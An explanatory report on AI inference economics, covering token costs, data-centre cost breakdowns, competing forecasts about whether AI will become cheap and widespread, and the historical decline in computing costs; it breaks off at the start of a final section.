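# Will falling chip and data-centre costs make AI services cheap enough to spread widely?

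## What an AI service costs to run and how its price is measured

An AI service is a product, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant, that uses a trained AI model to answer requests over the internet. Providers run their models on specialised chips in large data centres and recover the cost through subscriptions, advertising or a charge for each use. Better chips and better-run data centres made earlier kinds of computing cheap, and many people expect AI to become cheap enough in the same way that almost anyone can afford it. Sceptics say that chips, memory, electricity and water are limited, that harder tasks use more computing, and that a low price does not by itself lead to wide use.

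Part of the disagreement comes from using the word "cost" for four different figures: what a data centre's owner pays for hardware, what it costs to produce each unit of text, the price the company charges for that unit, and the customer's total bill, which depends on how much text the job needs. The price may be well above or below the cost of production, and any of these figures can fall while another rises.

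### From the question to the chip

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to explain a clause in a rental contract. Software first splits the question into tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. A token is roughly three-quarters of an English word. The service usually sends the model other text too, such as the contract and the earlier conversation, so the input tends to be much longer than the answer. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, cites usage data in which the average request has about 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens.

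The request then travels to a data centre, which can be far away. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to get from Texas to New York, while a model takes around ten seconds to write a 1,000-word reply.

An AI data centre contains rows of cabinets, called racks, full of AI chips, which are processors built for the large amounts of parallel arithmetic that AI models require. Nvidia sells the most. Its chips are called GPUs (graphics processing units) because they descend from graphics chips. Google designs its own, called TPUs. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the leading AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. One common Nvidia rack, the GB200 NVL72, holds 72 GPUs and is a little over two metres tall. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack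 in an ordinary data centre. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so operators pump liquid through metal plates mounted on the chips.

Inference is the work of answering requests, as distinct from training, which produces the model. Inference has two stages. During prefill, the chips process all the input tokens at once and store the intermediate results. During decoding, they generate the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on those before it.

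Decoding strains the rack's memory more than its processors. Epoch AI did the calculation for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot that anyone can download and run. The model has about a trillion parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. At half a byte each, they fill 500 gigabytes. For every decoding step, the rack has to move all of them out of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory mounted beside each processor, which takes a little under a millisecond.

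A rack that answered one user at a time would spend most of its time moving the same parameters repeatedly. Providers therefore answer many users in a batch, so that one pass through the parameters yields a token for each user. With inputs of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, Epoch AI's formula gives about 110,000 output tokens a second for a rack with 100 simultaneous users, and about 670,000 with 870 users. Beyond that point, arithmetic limits the speed, and adding users only slows everyone's answers. Real racks are slower than these ideal figures. Epoch AI's final estimate was about 400,000 tokens a second, after it added a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check, and then fitted its estimates to 111 benchmark runs.

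The length of the input matters even more. Epoch AI estimated that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion output tokens a second from 8,000-token inputs. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, which are common in long coding sessions, the same chips could generate only 500 million a second, a fortieth as many.

### Hardware cost, cost per token, token price and bill per task

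Hardware cost is what a company pays for equipment, such as the roughly $34,000 that Nvidia's H100 chip sold for on its release in 2022. An hourly cost is more useful for comparisons. This is either the GPU rental price (what a customer pays to use one chip for one hour) or the owner's total cost per hour, which includes the chip's share of networking, building and power.

The cost per token follows from the hourly cost and the speed. SemiAnalysis' *Cost per million tokens*, a reference page from a firm that benchmarks AI chips, gives the formula, and NVIDIA publishes the same one:

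cost per million tokens = hourly cost of a chip ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600) × 1,000,000

A hypothetical chip that costs $2.35 an hour and produces 1,000 tokens a second would produce 3.6 million tokens in an hour (3,600 seconds), at a cost of about $0.65 per million. A chip that costs $3.00 an hour but produces 2,000 tokens a second would bring that down to about $0.42. Although the second chip costs over a quarter more per hour, its cost per token is over a third lower. So a rise in chip prices or rents, such as the rise in GPU rental prices in 2026, does not necessarily make an answer more expensive.

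Nvidia's newer GB300 rack costs about 20% more per chip-hour than the GB200, but each chip has 50% more high-bandwidth memory, which allows the work to be divided more efficiently. When SemiAnalysis tested both on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a very large Chinese open-weight model, the GB300 delivered up to 2.31 times as many tokens per dollar at moderate serving speeds, reducing the cost per token by up to 57%.

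The cost per token on the same chip varies with the number format and the model. On Nvidia's B200, switching from one four-bit format to another cut Kimi's cost per token by a factor of about 2.5. The choice of model matters even more. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, which uses hardware costs from July 2026, lists $0.12 per million tokens for Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion parameters, and $1.41 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion. Both figures are for the B300 chip at a fast 200 tokens a second per user. Such figures are comparable only if they count the same tokens, whether input, output or both.

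The token price is what the customer pays per million tokens, and it includes whatever margin the seller can get. In May 2026 Moonshot charged $4.00 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6, while OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI guessed that OpenAI kept about half of its price as gross margin, the part of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, and that Moonshot sold close to cost. If the guess is right, GPT-5.5 cost less than four times as much per token to run as Kimi K2.6, and the rest of the price gap was margin.

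Token prices are also hard to compare over time because the models change. A company that halves its price may have made its model cheaper to run, or may be selling a smaller one. Researchers therefore often track the price at fixed performance, which is the lowest price on a given date for any model that reaches a given test score. This price can fall very fast even while the price of a frontier model, one of the most capable available, stays the same.

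The bill for a task is the token price multiplied by the number of tokens the task uses. At $4.00 per million, the output of a 1,000-token answer costs 0.4 cents. A coding agent, a program in which a model works through many steps on its own, might write 500,000 tokens before it finishes, and that output costs $2.00. If the price then halves but a more ambitious agent writes four times as many tokens, the bill doubles to $4.00. (Input tokens, which providers usually charge at a lower rate, come on top.)

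### What a gigawatt of computing costs

The most useful public breakdown of the costs behind the formula's hourly figure is a model from Epoch AI. It covers a hypothetical US data centre owned by a hyperscaler, one of the giant cloud companies such as Microsoft or Amazon. The centre's computing equipment has a rated power of 1 gigawatt, about the average electricity use of Seattle. Epoch AI scaled up and revised an earlier estimate for a 100-megawatt site, from *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, and put the cost at about $8.5 billion a year.

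Most of that is the yearly share of things bought at the start. To turn a purchase into an annualised cost, Epoch AI multiplies it by a capital recovery factor:

factor = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the yearly cost of capital, the return that lenders and shareholders require on the money tied up, and n is the number of years the equipment lasts. If the cost of capital is assumed to be 8%, equipment that lasts five years has a factor of 0.25. Dividing the price by five would give a factor of 0.20, and the extra 0.05 covers the cost of capital. Something that lasts fifteen years has a factor of about 0.12. Epoch AI uses factors of 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings, so $1 million of servers adds $240,000 to the yearly cost and $1 million of buildings adds $130,000.

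Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives an up-front cost of $38 billion and running costs of $0.9 billion a year, with servers making up 60% of the total yearly cost. The rest of the breakdown below follows from these figures, the two factors and the electricity calculation further on.

| Item | Up-front cost | Yearly cost | Share of yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers, including the AI chips | $21 billion | $5.1 billion | 60% |
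| Building, land, substations and outside cabling | $14 billion | $1.8 billion | 21% |
| Networking between servers | $3 billion | $0.7 billion | 8% |
| Electricity | – | $0.6 billion | 7% |
| Maintenance, staff, taxes, water and other running costs | – | $0.3 billion | 4% |
| Total | $38 billion | $8.5 billion | 100% |

The split between building and networking is approximate, because small rounding differences in the factors shift it noticeably. The overall breakdown is more certain. Servers and networking make up a little under two-thirds of Epoch AI's up-front total, and *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) similarly estimated that about two-thirds of the roughly $41 billion cost of a 1-gigawatt AI campus goes to computing equipment.

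Costs per gigawatt can be hard to compare because some people count only the power of the computing equipment and others count the power of the whole site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives an older estimate as $44 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment power, or about $30 billion per gigawatt of site power.

Electricity is a fairly small part of the cost. Epoch AI assumes that a gigawatt (1 million kilowatts) of equipment draws 71% of its rated power on average, or 710,000 kilowatts. Cooling and other overheads add to this. They are measured by power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total electricity use divided by the part that reaches the computing equipment. With a PUE of 1.14, the site draws about 809,000 kilowatts, which comes to 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours over the 8,760 hours in a year. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, this electricity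 costs about $0.59 billion, or 7% of $8.5 billion.

Other assumptions give a larger electricity bill, but it is still a minor part of the total cost. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* cites an estimate of $1.3 billion a year from analysts at the brokerage Bernstein, which assumes electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and, in effect, equipment running at full power all year. Using that figure in Epoch AI's model would make electricity about 14% of the yearly total. According to estimates gathered by Epoch AI, a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot uses less energy than running a microwave oven for ten seconds. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs less than 0.03 cents.

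Dividing the yearly cost of a gigawatt by the number of chip-hours it supports gives a rough cost per chip-hour for the cost-per-token formula. Each rack draws more than 100 kilowatts, so a gigawatt supports at most 10,000 racks, or 720,000 GPUs. Spread over all of those GPUs and every hour of the year, $8.5 billion is at least $1.35 per chip-hour, including roughly nine cents for electricity. A customer who rents the chip pays more, because the owner wants a profit and cannot rent out every chip for every hour.

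Epoch AI describes its model as stylised, and no actual data centre matches it. In the model, every server is a GB200 NVL72 and all the power comes from the grid. Many new sites generate some of their own power, which would probably make the facility more expensive. Electricity, land, wages and construction are US averages, and the tax breaks are uncertain because many of the agreements are only partly public. The yearly cost would be about $13 billion if the servers lasted three years and about $7 billion if they lasted seven.

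The server prices need the most caution because they predate the 2026 increases. Servers make up so much of the yearly cost that a 20% rise in their price would add about 12% to it, compared with between 1% and 2% for the same rise in the price of electricity.

These costs cover only running a finished model. Developers' prices must eventually also cover training it and the research and failed experiments that came before. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's spending for 2025 from press reports of the company's own projections, so the numbers are somewhat speculative. It put inference at about $2.7 billion and computing for training and research at $4.1 billion. Two Chinese companies published firmer figures when they listed on the stock market, and they spent an even larger share of their computing budgets on research. MiniMax spent $142 million on computing for research and development in the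 first three quarters of 2025, and $38 million on inference. In the first half of that year, Z.ai spent $183 million on computing for research and development and $9 million on inference.

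## Who expects cheap AI, who doubts it, and where they disagree

People who expect cheap AI disagree about whether prices will fall mostly because of cheaper hardware or because of better algorithms and competition between sellers. Some sceptics expect the most useful AI to stay expensive, while others think price was never the main thing keeping people from using AI. Few people fit entirely into one of these groups, and several have a commercial interest in the question.

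### Hardware and scale will make AI cheap

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, has made the boldest forecasts. In his essay *Three Observations* (2025), he wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI "falls about 10x every 12 months", and that lower prices lead to much more use. As an example, he says OpenAI's price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. He compares this with Moore's law, the long-standing trend in chip-making, which he puts at a doubling every 18 months. At that rate, chip performance per dollar would have less than doubled between the two models, so most of the price drop must have come from something other than improvements in chips.

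Altman's second essay, *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), ties the forecast more directly to hardware. He imagines robots that mine minerals, drive trucks and run factories, and so build more robots, chip plants and data centres. Once machines do that work, he argues, "the cost of intelligence should eventually converge to near the cost of electricity". He leaves most of the reasoning unstated, but it seems to be that data centres are expensive because of the labour at every stage of making them, and that automation would leave energy as the main remaining cost. In Epoch AI's model of a gigawatt data centre, electricity is only 7% of the yearly cost, so if everything else became free, computing would cost about a fourteenth as much. The tenfold yearly fall in *Three Observations* would reduce costs as much in only 14 months.

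*The Gentle Singularity* ends with the promise of "intelligence too cheap to meter". At an infrastructure conference in March 2026, Altman conceded that the energy industry had used the same phrase and that it "didn't quite work". He also described a future in which people buy intelligence "on a meter", like water, according to Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*. But he said that without enough computing capacity, "the price gets really high" and AI goes to rich people. OpenAI has an obvious interest in forecasting cheap, abundant AI, because it commits to infrastructure long before the revenue arrives and the forecast helps to justify the spending.

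Nvidia argues that newer chips make AI cheaper even when they cost more per hour. In April 2026 it told customers to compare chips by cost per token rather than by hourly price or raw speed per dollar. In its example, which uses the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1, an H200 from Nvidia's older Hopper generation costs $1.41 an hour and produces 90 tokens a second, while a GB300 costs $2.65 an hour and produces 6,000. The cost per million tokens falls about 35-fold, from $4.20 to $0.12. In July it said that its next system, Vera Rubin, produces tokens at a tenth of the GB200's cost.

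In Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026) of his March keynote, chief executive Jensen Huang says that Moore's law "has run out of steam" and that the gains now come from designing chips, networks and software together rather than from smaller transistors. In one of his examples, Nvidia updated only the software on an existing system, and the average speed rose from about 700 tokens a second to nearly 5,000. Huang has a commercial interest in promoting these gains, and in the same speech he said he could see demand of at least $1 trillion through 2027.

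The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) makes a more moderate forecast. It predicts that by 2030 a model with one trillion parameters will cost providers over 90% less to run than it did in 2025. It expects the savings to come from more efficient chips and infrastructure, better model design, fuller use of each chip, more chips specialised for inference, and moving some work to devices outside the data centre. A tenfold fall over five years is about 37% a year, much slower than Altman's tenfold fall every year. Much of the gap arises because Gartner tracks a model of fixed size while Altman tracks a fixed level of ability, which developers keep finding ways to get from smaller models. Gartner sells advice to companies on both sides of the market, so it has no clear stake in low prices, though its announcement advertises two reports for clients.

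### The argument in five premises

To get from cheaper hardware to widespread AI, every one of these has to hold:

1. The hardware that runs AI keeps getting cheaper for the work it does.
2. Hardware dominates the cost of AI, so cheaper hardware makes answers cheaper to produce.
3. Providers pass the savings on to their customers.
4. The computing used per task does not grow faster than the savings.
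5. Price is what holds back wider use.

Premise 2 could mean that hardware makes up most of the cost, or that changes in hardware explain most of the change in what an answer costs. Servers and networking do make up about two-thirds of the yearly cost in Epoch AI's model. But the argument also needs the second claim, which does not follow from the first. If a developer finds a way to answer the same question with a tenth of the computing, the cost falls by about 90% on the same machines, and hardware is still about two-thirds of what remains.

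Altman comes closest to holding all five premises, since he links falling costs directly to greater use. Nvidia makes claims only about the cost of production. It advertises a lower cost per token to its customers as something that "grows the profit margin on every interaction served", not as a saving to pass on. Gartner rejects premise 3 outright, at least for business customers, and also rejects premise 4.

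### Better algorithms and competition will do most of the work

Guido Appenzeller, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was early to state this view, in *Welcome to LLMflation* (2024). He tracked the price of the cheapest model that could score at least 42 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In November 2021 that was OpenAI's GPT-3, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later it was Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, at $0.06. For a score of 83, which GPT-4 was the first to reach in March 2023, the price had fallen by a factor of about 62. He concluded that the cost of equal performance was falling about tenfold a year, the same rate Altman gave three months later.

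Appenzeller noted that personal computers got cheaper largely because transistors improved at a steady, predictable pace. He listed six causes for the falling price of language models, and better chips are only one of them. Developers also began to store a model's numbers in 4 bits instead of 16, wrote software that needs less computing and less memory traffic, trained smaller models on more text, and improved the later stages of training. The sixth cause is that companies such as Meta released open-weight models that rival providers could host, which reduced profit margins. Shrinking models can have a very large effect. Appenzeller's example is a model with 1 billion parameters that outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model from three years before. With the smaller model, a chip has to move only 1/175 as many numbers at every decoding step.

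Appenzeller expected prices to keep falling but thought the pace might slow, because not all of these savings can continue. For instance, reducing a model's numerical precision from 16 bits to 4 shrinks it fourfold but leaves only 4 bits to cut. His firm invests in AI companies, many of which buy tokens, and the essay closes with a pitch to founders.

Researchers with less at stake have come to similar conclusions. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, a study from MIT, attribute the largest part of the recent fall in prices to algorithmic progress, ahead of both hardware and competition. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of a given capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year, partly because developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones (distillation) and teach models to reason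 in fewer words. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost was about a third as much.

Epoch AI has its own doubts about how far this can go. Heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use, so the measured fall may overstate the real one. There is probably also a size below which a model cannot work well as an agent, however cleverly its developers train it.

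People in this camp agree that AI will become cheap, but they reject premise 2 in its causal sense. Competition from open-weight models gives them a reason to believe premise 3. Their disagreement with the hardware optimists matters most in a chip shortage, because if better algorithms account for most of the fall in prices, answers can keep getting cheaper while chips get more expensive. But the two causes are partly linked, since developers find better algorithms by running experiments on the same scarce chips. MiniMax and Z.ai both spent several times as much on computing for research as on inference. A long shortage would therefore probably slow progress in algorithms too.

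### Scarce supply and growing use will keep useful AI expensive

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, has developed the argument about growing use in most detail. It starts from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever worked. As Epoch AI summarises the argument, this training helps mainly by teaching a model to make good use of longer outputs. The model can then do harder tasks, but only by generating many more tokens. A company can spread the cost of training over all its users. For example, a $1 billion training run adds $1 to the cost of each answer if the model gives a billion answers, and 10 cents if it gives ten billion. But the company has to pay for generating tokens with every answer, however many people use the model.

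Ord also argues that more training is a poor substitute for longer answers. He compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model (a model that works through a problem at length before answering). On a mathematics competition, using a hundred times more computing for inference raised the score from around 20% to around 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from around 33% to around 66%, about half as much. At that rate, the computing used for training would have to grow a hundredfold twice, or 10,000 times in all, to match the gain from inference.

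Epoch AI doubts the 10,000 figure because the charts have few data points and no numbers on their horizontal axes, and because training methods have probably improved since. More importantly, it argues that the high cost would be temporary. Suppose a job costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it. If costs fall tenfold a year, the same job will cost $500 two years later.

Whether that answers Ord depends on what people want to buy. The fall in price helps someone who needs the same job done every year, but it may not help someone who always wants the best model available. Gundlach and colleagues found in the same data that a fixed level of performance got cheaper while the cost of running the best model of the day rose between 3- and 18-fold a year. They explain that if the price of inference falls tenfold but the next small improvement takes a hundred times as much inference, the best answer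 becomes ten times as expensive. They worry that access to the best models could become concentrated among users with large budgets.

Altman's own essay, *Three Observations*, contains a version of this problem. It first claims that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each equal step up in intelligence multiplies the resources needed. He answers that the value of each step grows even faster. That may well be true for a drug company, but a school might still be unable to pay for the more intelligent model.

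Gartner estimates that AI agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as chatbots. It also forecasts a tenfold fall in the cost per token, so an agent's task in 2030 would cost between half and three times as much as a chatbot's task in 2025, even if providers passed on the full saving. The firm expects total inference costs to rise. Will Sommer, the analyst behind the forecast, warned product managers not to confuse "the deflation of commodity tokens with the democratization of frontier reasoning". Altman said in 2026 that customers' AI spending had gone from something nobody raised to "a huge issue", as reported in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman admits AI token costs are becoming 'a huge issue'*.

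The other sceptical argument is about supply, and some of its best statements come from people who also promise cheap AI. In his March keynote, Nvidia's Huang said that short-term GPU prices were "skyrocketing" and that cloud rents were rising even for Ampere chips, which Nvidia had started shipping some six years earlier. He added that power limits every data centre: "A one gigawatt factory will never become two." According to Rev's transcript, Altman told the infrastructure conference that OpenAI was always short of capacity. He was confident about electricity in the long term but "hoping for a miracle" in efficiency to buy time until then. While demand exceeds supply, chip owners can charge more for their chips, and Premise 1 fails if rents rise faster than the chips' output.

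Both men also gain from talk of scarcity, because it encourages customers to order early and investors to pay for construction. Altman sides with the optimists on water, and estimates that the average ChatGPT query uses about a fifteenth of a teaspoon. But that average is a poor guide to how much water an agent uses when it runs for hours, and a town short of water has to worry about a site's total use, not its use per question.

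### Price is not the main obstacle

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject premise 5. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI's "transformative economic and societal impacts will be slow (on the timescale of decades)". Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies this line as the core of their view. Cheap tokens would do little to shorten that timescale, because most of the delay comes after the technology exists.

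Narayanan, in his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, divides the development and spread of AI into stages. Invention produces a method, such as the language model. Innovation turns the method into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early adopters then try the product, and people and organisations adapt to it afterwards. Each stage takes time, and Narayanan stresses the first gap, between a capable model and a useful product. *AI as Normal Technology* compares this with electric power in factories. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after the first power stations. The large gains came after they rearranged whole factories around production lines, a change that required more than cheaper electricity.

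In a more recent example, quoted by the technology publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan points to how few people used reasoning models about a year after the first ones appeared. By Altman's own account, under 1% of ChatGPT's free users and under 7% of its paying users used them on a given day. Narayanan concludes that changing workflows and learning new skills are "the real bottleneck". The figure for paying users is the stronger evidence, because their subscriptions already included these models, whereas a provider has good reason to ration its most expensive models among free users.

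Narayanan and Kapoor implicitly concede in the essay that price matters for first use. In a passage quoted in oliviahelens's critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they discuss a survey in which generative AI spread faster than the personal computer had. They object that the comparison ignores hours of use and the high cost of buying a PC. People may have tried AI quickly because trying it cost them so little. That would support the essay's view that early uptake is a weak sign of deep change.

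Appenzeller argues the opposite, that each tenfold fall in cost makes new products worth building. He calculates that a model of GPT-3's quality could process every word a person speaks in a year, at ten hours of talking a day, for about $2. That became possible without anyone rearranging a factory, though someone still has to build the product and find people who want it. Narayanan and Kapoor are academics who don't sell AI services, but they are working on a book about their thesis and so have a reputational stake in it.

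### What would count against each side

Evidence can settle most of these disagreements, at least in principle, because each premise makes a difference to something measurable.

| Premise | Who rejects or doubts it | What would count against the premise | What would count against its critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hardware keeps getting cheaper | Those who expect lasting shortages | Chip prices and rents rise faster than output per chip | The hardware cost of a token keeps falling even while demand is high |
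| 2. Hardware dominates the cost | Appenzeller, Gundlach and colleagues, Epoch AI (in the causal sense) | Price at fixed performance falls much faster than the cost of computing | The two fall at about the same rate |
| 3. Savings reach customers | Gartner | Token prices stay level while production costs fall | Prices follow costs down, and sellers still cover their costs |
| 4. Use per task does not outgrow the savings | Ord, Gartner | The bill for a typical finished task keeps rising | That bill falls, even for tasks that agents do |
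| 5. Price holds back use | Narayanan and Kapoor | Large price cuts bring few new users or uses | New groups of people and firms start using AI soon after a price cut, without first reorganising their work |

The conclusion can hold even if a premise fails. If premise 2 fails because algorithms are driving the fall in prices, AI still gets cheap. If premise 4 fails only for agents, chatbots could become almost free while agents remain a serious business expense, and Ord and Epoch AI would each be partly right. A failure of premise 5 would hurt the optimists' case more, because AI could spread less widely than they expect even if they were right about every price.

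Rising total spending on AI does not refute premise 4, because people may be paying for more tasks at a lower price each. A fall in the average token price also does not prove that hardware got cheaper or that sellers passed on their savings. Two indexes of token prices fell by about half during 2026, partly because business customers had switched to cheaper open-weight models, as Phillips (2026) reported for Axios in *The AI boom has a new complication*.

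## The record of falling computing costs

More than a century of data bears on the optimists' first premise, that hardware keeps getting cheaper for the work it does. Moore's law, the best-known part of that record, began as an argument about cost, though people usually quote it as a rule about how many transistors fit on a chip.

### Moore, Nordhaus and the price of a calculation

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, head of research at the chip-maker Fairchild Semiconductor, calculated how many components, such as transistors, a manufacturer should put on one circuit to minimise the cost of each. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package, but crowded circuits are more often defective, so beyond some number the cost per component rises. In 1965 that number was 50. Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, when each component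 would cost a tenth as much, and 65,000 by 1975. This meant doubling every year, a rate he extrapolated from only five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. He later lengthened the doubling time to two years.

Moore's figures for 1970 imply that the price of a circuit would double, since it would have twenty times as many components, each at a tenth of the price. AI chips have followed the same pattern, with newer generations usually costing more but doing the same work for less.

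The Yale economist William Nordhaus measured that work directly in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). He gathered prices and speeds for 253 devices, from early calculating machines to the personal computers of 2006. One unit in his index is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. He measured mechanical calculators mostly by the time they take to add, early computers by a formula that also counts memory and the length of the numbers, and recent computers by standard test programs. His cost figures include running costs and a yearly charge for the machine, which assumes 10% interest, 10% depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year.

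A series that combines different tests could accumulate errors over such a long period. To check, a colleague of Nordhaus ran 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on an ordinary PC. The PC was 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion in the index, which is very close for a series that long.

Nordhaus found that the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between hand arithmetic and 2006. Almost all of that came after about 1944. The step from a skilled clerk to the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s was worth perhaps a factor of ten. Nordhaus gives logarithmic rates, on which a doubling every year counts as 69%. In ordinary yearly growth they look like this:

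| Period | Logarithmic rate | Growth in computing per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 0.6% a year | over a century |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 57% a year | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 53% a year | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 44% a year | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 24% a year | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 110% a year | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 84% a year | 1.1 years |

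The pace varied too much to treat any one of these rates as the natural speed of progress. The slowest postwar decade came after Moore's paper, and Nordhaus could not explain why progress slowed then. Costs began falling rapidly about twenty years before that paper, when computers still used vacuum tubes, so the rapid fall did not depend on shrinking transistors.

His series covers only calculation. The US government's price index for computers fell less than half as fast, partly because a computer contains much besides its processor. In late 2005 a Dell desktop cost $809, including $218 for the processor.

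### Two ways to project a falling cost

The simplest model is a constant yearly rate, which researchers often call the generalised Moore's law:

cost after t years = starting cost × e^(−μt)

Here μ is the logarithmic rate of decline. With μ at 0.40, the cost falls by a third each year.

The other model comes from Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of aircraft in 1936. Under Wright's law, cost depends on experience rather than on the calendar:

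cost = cost of the first unit × Q^(−w)

Q is cumulative output, the total number of units ever made, and w measures how fast manufacturers learn. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so a w of 0.32 means a 20% drop in cost per doubling. The same law works for performance if we reverse the sign of the exponent, as in *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space* (2021).

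In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested the models on data for 62 technologies, from beer to transistors. They fitted each model to the data before a past date and compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law forecast best, but the constant-rate model was close behind. The two were close because output of most technologies also grows at a roughly constant rate. If cumulative output grows at logarithmic rate r, then μ = w × r, and nobody can use the data to tell the two models apart. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, found the same with 51 products and a different statistical method.

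Wright's law and the constant-rate model give different forecasts when output growth changes. If each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost by 20%, and cumulative output has been doubling every two years, both models predict a fall of about 11% a year. If a boom then quadruples cumulative output in a single year, Wright's law predicts a 36% fall that year, while the constant-rate model still predicts 11%. If production then stops, Wright's law predicts no further fall.

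The Second World War is a good test of whether making more of a product lowers its cost, because governments ordered military goods to fight the war, not because the goods had become cheap. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) found that production experience and progress that would have happened anyway lowered costs by roughly similar amounts. A boom in AI chips should therefore make them cheaper somewhat faster, but by less than Wright's law alone would suggest.

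### The record for AI chips

Progress seemed to be slowing in the 2010s. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017), from a group that researches the future of AI, estimated that the cheapest graphics chips were gaining tenfold in speed per dollar every 10 to 16 years, or 15% to 26% a year. Over the previous quarter century, a tenfold gain had taken about four years.

In 2022 Epoch AI studied 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, a growth rate of 33% a year. The doubling time was 2.07 years for 26 GPUs used to train notable AI models, and 2.95 years for the best-value GPU of each month. The latter gives a tenfold gain in just under ten years, which roughly matches AI Impacts' estimate. Epoch AI put the most trust in the figure for all GPUs. The sample of 26 GPUs was small, and its faster growth might only have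 meant that laboratories had started to buy better chips.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT, extends the record to 2025 with data on 102 Nvidia GPU models released since 2007. Speed in 16-bit arithmetic, where each number takes up 16 binary digits, grew 62.3% a year. Launch prices grew 14.8% a year, so speed per dollar grew 40.8% a year. In 32-bit arithmetic, speed per dollar grew 31.3% a year. Adjusting for inflation would make both speed-per-dollar figures somewhat higher.

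Both studies give a chip that sold a few thousand units the same weight as one that sold millions. For its 2026 series, Epoch AI instead divided the total computing performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them. It found that performance per dollar, adjusted for inflation, grew 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years.

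Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. Blackwell chips accounted for a fifth of the spending in Epoch AI's data in the last quarter of 2024 and nearly four-fifths a year later. Epoch AI estimates that the older H100's performance per dollar rose by only a quarter in almost three years, and that at the end of 2025 a GB300 offered 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as an H100. On this evidence, hardware costs fall mainly through product launches and much less through discounts on existing products.

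A three-year period that includes one big launch could easily mislead, so a longer comparison is useful. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100, Nvidia's data-centre chip of 2016, but is roughly 200 times as fast. Performance per dollar thus rose 37-fold over about nine years, which is also 49% a year. The jump after mid-2024 therefore looks like a return to trend after a flat spell. Both figures use the same measure of performance, so the longer comparison tests the choice of period but not the method.

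The match counts slightly against Wright's law. Quarterly spending on the chips that Epoch AI tracks rose about 16-fold between early 2023 and late 2025, from $3.8 billion to $60 billion, but performance per dollar did not clearly improve any faster. One likely reason is that AI chips share factories and methods with phone and PC chips, so the relevant manufacturing experience grew much less than AI chip sales did. Another is that the prices buyers pay include Nvidia's profit, so production costs may have fallen faster than prices did. In the same data, Google's TPU v6e gives about 2.5 times as much peak performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, largely because Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners for the TPU.

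### What peak speed per dollar leaves out

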